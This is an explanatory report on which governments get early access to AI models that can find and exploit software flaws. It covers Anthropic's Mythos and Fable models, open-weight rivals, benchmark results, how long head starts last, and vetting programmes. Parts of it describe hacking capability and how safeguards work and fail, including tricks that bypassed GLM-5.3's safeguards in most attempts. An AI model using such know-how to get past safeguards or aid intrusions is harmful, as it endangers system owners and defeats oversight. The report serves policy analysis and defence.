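# Which governments get early access to AI models that can hack, and what follows between states

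## What access to a cyber-capable model means

A few AI models can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Instead, it offered the model to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. States have since faced diplomatic questions about which governments can use such models, how early they get access, and who can withdraw it.

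A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws well enough that its developer or a government considers general release a security risk. A restricted-access model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that the developer offers only to approved users. Early access is any access a government or company gets before the public does, even if the public never gets it.

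Very few countries can grant access to a cyber-capable model. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) distinguish producer states, which host the developers of the leading models, from dependent states. In practice, the producers are the United States and China, and all other countries are dependent to varying degrees. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, but add that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

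### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that somebody could use to do harm. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls in its glossary definition, but the flaws at issue here are mostly mistakes in code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which block of the picture. Every entry starts as 65,535, which the programmers took to mean "no owner yet". Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the choice did no harm. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last is number 65,535. The program then treats a nonexistent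 block as part of that slice, writes data outside the memory it should use, and crashes. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, for example to crash a machine, read a secret or take control. Finding a flaw does not guarantee an exploit. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to do much with them. Attackers often need to chain several flaws. Mythos Preview chained flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

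A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. The person who finds the flaw confirms it and reports it privately to the software's maintainer, who writes and publishes a patch. Every user then has to install it. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's makers don't know of it, and an N-day once it is public but many machines still lack the patch. N-days are still dangerous because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed, and work back to the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that this used to be slow, specialised work, which gave defenders time. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after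 Microsoft's patch. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour. Windows Autopatch, one of the faster systems for distributing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices.

Finding flaws faster therefore creates a lot of work for people who had no part in finding them. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems. The speed also explains why governments care about timing, since those with early access have a head start in which to find and fix flaws before others have a comparable model.

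### Why one model serves both sides

Attack and defence require the same work until nearly the last step. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the model received a program's source code on an isolated machine and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. It read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with steps for reproducing the fault and a proof-of-concept exploit. The exploit shows a defender that the flaw is real and worth an engineer's time, but an attacker could use it to attack systems that run the program.

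Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, not from specific training by Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at patching. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as defenders eventually did from fuzzers, older tools that feed a program random input until it fails. But they acknowledge that attackers could gain more in the short term if laboratories release such models carelessly. This is a developer's forecast about its own product, but government advice has been similar. In April, New Zealand's NCSC warned of faster and larger attacks in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), and told defenders to look for ways to use AI themselves.

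The overlap makes it hard to build safeguards, the filters and training that make a model refuse or divert dangerous requests, because a request to find security flaws in code may come from its owner or from an attacker. Anthropic responded in June 2026 by selling one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. A government that subscribes to Fable 5 gets the same access as any other customer. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at its launch on 9 June only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

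### Weights and served access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Most users of the leading American models have only served access, which means they send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive answers back. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when Anthropic serves models this way, the weights never leave the company's servers.

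Whoever hosts a model keeps control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the number of requests, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, revoke one user's access or discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the host loses all of these powers over that copy.

A developer can cut off a served model quickly because it has nothing to retrieve. It changes a setting on its own side, and the customer's next request fails. The June directive, the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showed how fast this can happen. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, and Rozenshtein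 writes that it pulled both models for everyone "within hours". Earlier in the dispute, officials had reportedly given Anthropic only 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, according to a source familiar with the company cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Agencies of the producer state's own government can lose access too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that parts of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, had lost access.

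However, a user who loses access to the model still knows about any flaws they have already found, and any patches already made stay in place.

Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It offered served access at once and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). For those eleven days, Moonshot could have shut out any user. After that, neither Moonshot nor Beijing could take the model back from a government that had saved a copy. Such a government still needs the machines and engineers to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cautions that a small hospital or a national laboratory can really use a model only later than its publication date suggests.

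### Five kinds of access

Newspapers report that a government "has access" to a model when they may mean any of five things.

The most limited form of access is advance notice, usually a briefing from the developer. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions briefings for the American and British governments around the April announcement. Officials can then warn banks and power companies and prepare their own staff. Within hours of the announcement, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in bank executives to warn them. But officials who get only a briefing must rely on the developer's account of what the model can do, and they can't use the model to search their own systems for flaws.

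Some governments may get a list of the flaws someone else has found with the model, but not the model itself. In June Anthropic promised to give US agencies its reports on hostile activity before publication, and to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that a presidential order of 2 June had established. A government can use the findings to patch the listed flaws, and an intelligence service can exploit a flaw if it learns of it before the patch comes out. But an outsider chooses which software to examine, so the findings will not cover a finance ministry's in-house tax software unless someone has given the model that code.

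In pre-release testing, a government's specialists work directly with a model before the developer releases it. According to Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Testers can also measure what a model does with its safeguards off. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested leading American models this way in July, when they compared them with Kimi K3, so the results do not describe those models as customers ordinarily use them, as Woodward and Rogoyski caution. Testing helps a government judge how serious the threat is and may lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards, but it does not fix the government's own computers.

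Defensive use means that a government has permission to run the model on its own code and networks. One example is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that the agency had received Mythos Preview about a week earlier and still had no clear guidance from the White House. When the model runs on someone else's servers, the host can see the data a government sends through it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. A foreign defence ministry might hesitate to send its source code, and the list of vulnerabilities in it, to a company under another state's jurisdiction.

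Operational use means that intelligence or military bodies use the model against other people's systems. The NSA seems to have moved towards this gradually. According to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, it started with its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and has since begun to explore offensive operations. A government with this kind of access may have a reason to leave a flaw unpatched, unlike a purely defensive user.

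Press reports often blur these distinctions, sometimes because the reporters could not find out more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, but said it was unclear how. It added that most other organisations with the model were scanning their own systems. Which version a government has matters as much as how it uses it. CISA reportedly had access on 17 June, five days after the June directive had shut down Anthropic's newest models. This was possible because CISA had Mythos Preview, and the directive covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

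### The public bodies involved

UK AISI is the British government's testing institute for advanced AI. It examines models by voluntary agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It also works with the NCSC on defence, as in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's civilian testing body. CAISI cannot forbid a release, but another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers binding export controls.

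The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has wide legal powers for that work but no general power to license AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency was taking a key role in a testing programme that companies join voluntarily.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advises member states and coordinates among them, but it does not enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the Act for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

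### Chronology, April to December 2026

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409; Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the June directive; Anthropic disables both models for all users |
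| 26 June | The US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a day after the government lifts the controls |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer safeguards |
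| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its newest versions as of early December |

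## How large the head start is and how long it lasts

Early access to a model that can hack gives a government little advantage if the model is barely better than what everyone else can buy, or if others match it within weeks. UK AISI has measured the size of the lead and how fast it shrinks. What a government can do with the lead while it lasts is harder to measure, and depends heavily on how fast people can repair software.

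### The 32-step network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a planned route of 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the route. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

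Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that only a few weeks earlier, in March, Britain's NCSC had reported that no public model could finish a simulated attack of this kind. The best public models got a little more than halfway, and a full attempt cost about £65. Eighteen months before that, the best models had made almost no progress.

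AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved state, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower. Two governments that both have "Mythos Preview" could therefore have tools of quite different strength.

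The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This matters because the NCSC found in March that attacks by the models it had tested were fairly easy to detect. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but cannot tell how it would do against a well-defended one. However, the test may understate what a well-funded attacker could do, since results were still improving when the model reached the token limit.

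### Finding flaws and exploiting them

After Anthropic's April announcement, sceptics tried small open-weight models on one of the flaws the company had publicised, and they found it too. If a cheap model that anyone can download can find the same flaws, the argument for restricting the expensive one looks weak.

How much such a test proves depends on what the testers give the model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. A small model that receives only the faulty section of code has a much easier task, because someone has already done the searching. To be useful on a whole program, it would also have to avoid flagging the thousands of sections that contain no flaw, or false alarms would overwhelm its users.

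In June, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview for the research group Epoch AI in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* Ho concluded that the model was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

That split affects who loses most by being left out. A ministry securing its own software mainly needs to find flaws and can often fix them without a working exploit, while an intelligence service breaking into someone else's network needs the exploit. On Ho's reading, the best-documented part of the lead is the part most useful for attack, so a government that wants the model purely for defence may be missing less than the April headlines suggested.

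### Ten thousand flaws and few repairs

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 29 September 2026) reports that Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic credits these to the first 50 or so partners and rates them high or critical in severity. By a researcher's count in September, the finders had disclosed about 10% of the flaws and maintainers had fixed under 1%. Out of 10,000, that would be roughly 1,000 disclosed and fewer than 100 fixed.

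The count may miss some repairs, since a company that fixes its own internal code has no reason to announce it. Still, Carlini and colleagues also put the repaired share of Mythos Preview's early finds at under 1% in April, so nothing in the September count suggests that repair was catching up.

A better model speeds up the discovery of flaws far more than their repair. Suppose a program's maintainers can fix ten flaws a week and a model finds 100. After four weeks, they have fixed 40 and 360 are waiting. If the model finds twice as many, 760 are waiting and the number fixed is still 40. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is already that models find vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them.

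Attackers can work back from a fix to the flaw even earlier in open-source projects such as Firefox, which often put a fix into their public code before the next release reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether a freely downloadable model could exploit that gap. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that this was a controlled test, but on a browser with more than 200 million users. Mythos Preview could already do similar work, but attackers can use GLM-5.3 without any company's permission.

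*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in October, nicknamed "Black October". One of them, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system is working because more people and money are going into patching. Lambert also expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

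A government outside the programme still benefits when a Glasswing partner gets a flaw in Linux or Firefox fixed, because the patch is public and its ministries can install it on the same day as everyone else. But it cannot use the model to search its own code, and it has no say in which public software gets attention first. If its technicians are already behind with ordinary updates, access to a restricted model would mostly add to their backlog.

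### How far open-weight models trail

The head start ends when people without permission can run something comparable. Open-weight models are the usual yardstick, because nobody can withdraw them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the lag by matching an open-weight model to a closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. On short, self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it only kept up with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI therefore gives a range of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

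In its own assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also placed the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. AISI considers the upper end of its range less well supported because it rests on only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap.

The gap matters less for some attackers because open-weight models are cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

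A week after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones again, along with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In ExploitBench, the model is given the location of each flaw and scored on how far it gets in exploiting it. The lowest levels are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The next are reading and writing the program's memory, and then redirecting what the program does. The highest level is running any code on the target.

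Kimi K3 did not reach the top level on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did better at the lower levels, and its overall score of 32% was higher than GLM-5.2's 24%.

The simulated network gave a closer result:

| Model | Date | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | none |
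| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested (restricted) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (restricted) | after April 2026 | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest American models in the joint test (closed) | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

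One success in ten is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. On this one network, an open-weight model could occasionally do in July what no model had done before April. It was far behind on exploit writing, so a single figure for the lag hides how much the lag differs between the two tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few of their tests, and they switched off the American models' safeguards. The last row of the table also shows a second way the head start shrinks. By July, some publicly released closed models were finishing the network as often as the newer Mythos Preview. An ordinary customer could buy that level of ability within about three and a half months of the April announcement, though with safeguards that block much of its use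 for hacking.

Newer open-weight models have closed much of the gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A Chinese developer has therefore run a short early-access period of its own. On 17 September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

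Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in presenting unrestricted rivals as dangerous, so outside measurements are useful. They are a little less dramatic. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combined results from many tests into one index and put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave that figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, about when Anthropic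 announced Mythos Preview.

On the same day, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that its open release would not extend what free models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Removing the material therefore took away less than a fifth of what three months of further training had added.

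The most recent measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). AISI tested the models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures, which partly answers the complaint about the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June. Neither finished the hardest network. The lag was about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

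### A wait of 156 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The report that ENISA had access came 156 days later, on 10 September. The wait had to do with the EU having no legal claim to early access. AISI's July estimate gives a rough idea of what the EU lost by waiting.

The organisations that started in April had the full lead over open-weight models, whether that was four months (about 122 days) or seven (about 213). If it was four months, it had run out 34 days before the report, and ENISA got access after anyone with enough computers could have had a similar model. If it was seven months, ENISA had 57 days left, a little over a quarter of the lead.

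A lead in months can also be expressed as a lead in ability. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model four months ahead of its rival can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. That margin is useful, but a patient attacker could partly make up for it by splitting a long job into shorter ones.

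However, these sums wrongly treat Mythos Preview as a typical model. AISI calculated the 4 to 7 months from open-weight models that had caught up with closed models released no later than February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later and were some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. In July, it warned that its estimate could not predict when open-weight models would match these two.

Ho's review suggests that the average could understate the head start. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, and open-weight models kept following the old trend at their usual distance of 4 to 7 months, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. The head start would then have lasted until between March and June 2027, and ENISA's wait would have used up less than half of it.

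The head start did not last that long, because open-weight models also improved sharply. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview by September, while Epoch AI says it was close by October. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone could download in November, matched the newer Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the head start that began in April ended within about seven months on simulated networks, which is at the long end of AISI's range. It may have lasted longer for the hardest exploits. Kimi K3 failed at those completely in July, and Moonshot concedes that its newer model is still behind the best closed ones.

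The same delay can recur with each new model, which is probably the greater disadvantage of a slow start. Anthropic released Mythos 5 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 another 153 days later. A government that waited 156 days for every version would receive each one after others already had its successor.

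## How the laboratories choose who gets in

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no law specified whom it should admit. The company chose the first users itself, and many had already been running the model for several weeks. Since then it has moved towards application forms and published requirements, as OpenAI had begun to do in February. Neither company's published criteria cover how it would choose between two governments. A government body usually qualifies because it looks after important software or has a professional security team. Outsiders mostly have to infer how much its nationality matters from which bodies get access.

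### From 11 names to about 200 members

On 7 April, Anthropic named 11 outside organisations as launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. All 11 are American, and none is a government. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations without naming them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes the launch partners as 12 US tech companies, which is slightly inaccurate because it counts Anthropic itself and because the partners include a bank and a non-profit foundation.

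Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the members' use of the model. After that, the members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Many came from industries that had hardly featured in April, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model, so an organisation could be in the programme without yet having access.

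Anthropic did not publish a full list of the new members. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* relays a Financial Times report, by way of TechCrunch, that the group included Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, Okta, NATO and ENISA. The same report placed members in Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. All of this comes from one unnamed person. The list must also be incomplete, since it has only 14 countries and omits Britain. The report that ENISA had access came in September, three months after this one. The June report may have been premature, or the agency may have needed that long to meet the entry requirements.

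### Stated criteria and likely ones

Anthropic says it chooses organisations mainly because many others rely on their code and a successful attack on that code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Since the estimate applies to most partners rather than all, it is not an entry requirement.

Counting the people affected favours companies that sell software worldwide over national governments. No member state of the European Union has 100 million inhabitants, so a finance ministry there could lose its entire tax system and still fall short of that threshold, which Microsoft easily meets. For later rounds, Anthropic promised priority to more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the United States and abroad. Governments are not a category of their own,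 though a government might qualify under any of these.

Anthropic may also have weighed considerations it has not listed. Three of the 11 launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also give members access to the model through their cloud services. The 14 reported countries are all democracies and mostly American allies, and Anthropic has refused access to China. ComplexDiscovery points out that the company never described the June expansion as open to every jurisdiction. However, it is hard to tell how much of this reflects preference, because American companies write a large share of the world's most widely used software, and a developer that chose members purely by the reach of their software would have picked many of the same companies.

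Anthropic did not say in either announcement how many organisations it had turned down, who in the company made the decisions, or how it weighed a hospital against a software vendor. It is also unclear how much US officials influenced the decisions. In April the company said only that it was discussing the model with them. In June it said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of members "in collaboration with the US government".

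### Amodei's case for sharing with allies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closer to stating a principle. According to Lapshin and Kotova, he told the Financial Times in an April interview that it would be dangerous for any one company or country to control such technology alone, and that Anthropic was therefore working closely with others. In Fudan University's summary, his policy proposals centre on a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies, whose members would coordinate their handling of AI risks, share critical parts of the AI supply chain and tighten controls on chip exports.

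Amodei would also limit what friendly governments do with AI. The Decoder reports that he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a state's own population entirely illegitimate, even in a democracy. But he accepts the same tools against autocratic adversaries and wants democracies' intelligence services to weaken those states from within. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reported in September that he was open to oversight by the right coalition of elected governments, but worried that any single government could abuse the technology.

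These are general views about who should hold powerful AI. They don't commit Anthropic to giving any waiting ally a particular model by a particular date. They also leave open who decides whether a government has become too undemocratic to keep its access.

### Applying for Mythos since October

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for access to its most capable models on a much larger scale. As of 2 December, the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allowed approved applicants to use Mythos 5.2 and several other recent models with fewer safeguards, in one of three tiers.

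Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work, and declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. It allows up to 75 approved users to develop exploits. The organisation must declare that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A government red team must name its leader, give its approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply one proof of competence, which can be staff certificates, published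 work or a redacted test report. A company's in-house team must provide all this and document its employer's security programme. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but by December heavy demand was slowing them.

Specialized Access permits the riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. It is limited to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date. Every applicant, even one that runs a power grid, has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and that it needs to do things the Red Team tier doesn't allow.

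Existing Glasswing members move into this highest tier, and Anthropic said in October that they did not need new approval for the models then available. Organisations that Anthropic chose at its own discretion in April and June therefore keep their place, while newcomers must meet the published rules and satisfy the US government.

An allied government's red team can apply like anyone else, but it may fail for reasons it cannot change. In the October version of the rules, Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal environment, the risk that capabilities could leak, and the risk that someone could compel access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December Anthropic had removed this explanation from the page, so it is unclear whether it still applies these considerations. If it does, a foreign intelligence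 service and its contractors start at a disadvantage. The NSA, by contrast, was reportedly using Mythos Preview by April.

A refused applicant keeps any lower tier that Anthropic has approved and can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The rules describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

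Customers no longer need to go through this selection process to have Mythos 5 check their own code for flaws. Anthropic has put the model into its code scanner, Claude Security, for customers with an Enterprise plan (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 21 August 2026). The customer points the scanner at code it owns and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot give the model its own instructions. Anthropic reasons that a malicious user can steer a model in conversation but can do much less harm with a list of patches.

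Starting 136 days after the first Glasswing announcement, a ministry with an Enterprise plan could in principle scan its own code with Mythos 5 without being selected by Anthropic or Washington. It could not ask for an exploit, and its code would still pass through someone else's servers. The price has also fallen. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of Anthropic's original price for Mythos Preview.

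### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started by taking applications rather than hand-picking users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for applicants willing to prove more about themselves.

In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported on 22 April that the company had demonstrated it to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the US federal government. OpenAI had also briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The briefings did not necessarily give these governments early use of the model, as a source told Axios that government applicants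 went through the same vetting as commercial ones. On 30 April OpenAI promised to extend the scheme to governments "at every level", meaning federal, state and local, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. It made a separate offer to Brussels.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out the rules as of June 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the current model. Approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, which OpenAI thought sufficient for most of them. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised break-in tests and required stronger verification. OpenAI weighed the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It gave no measure for that ability, which left it a lot of room for judgement. A paid contract did not guarantee access to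 GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved users could ask support staff about a request the safeguards had blocked by mistake, but the rules described no way to contest a rejected application.

Google is harder to compare because it has also been given access to another laboratory's model. It develops rival models, but it was a launch partner in Glasswing and offers Mythos Preview to other members through its cloud. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Google, OpenAI and others were quietly seeking their own deals with the American national security establishment.

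The table compares the two companies' schemes.

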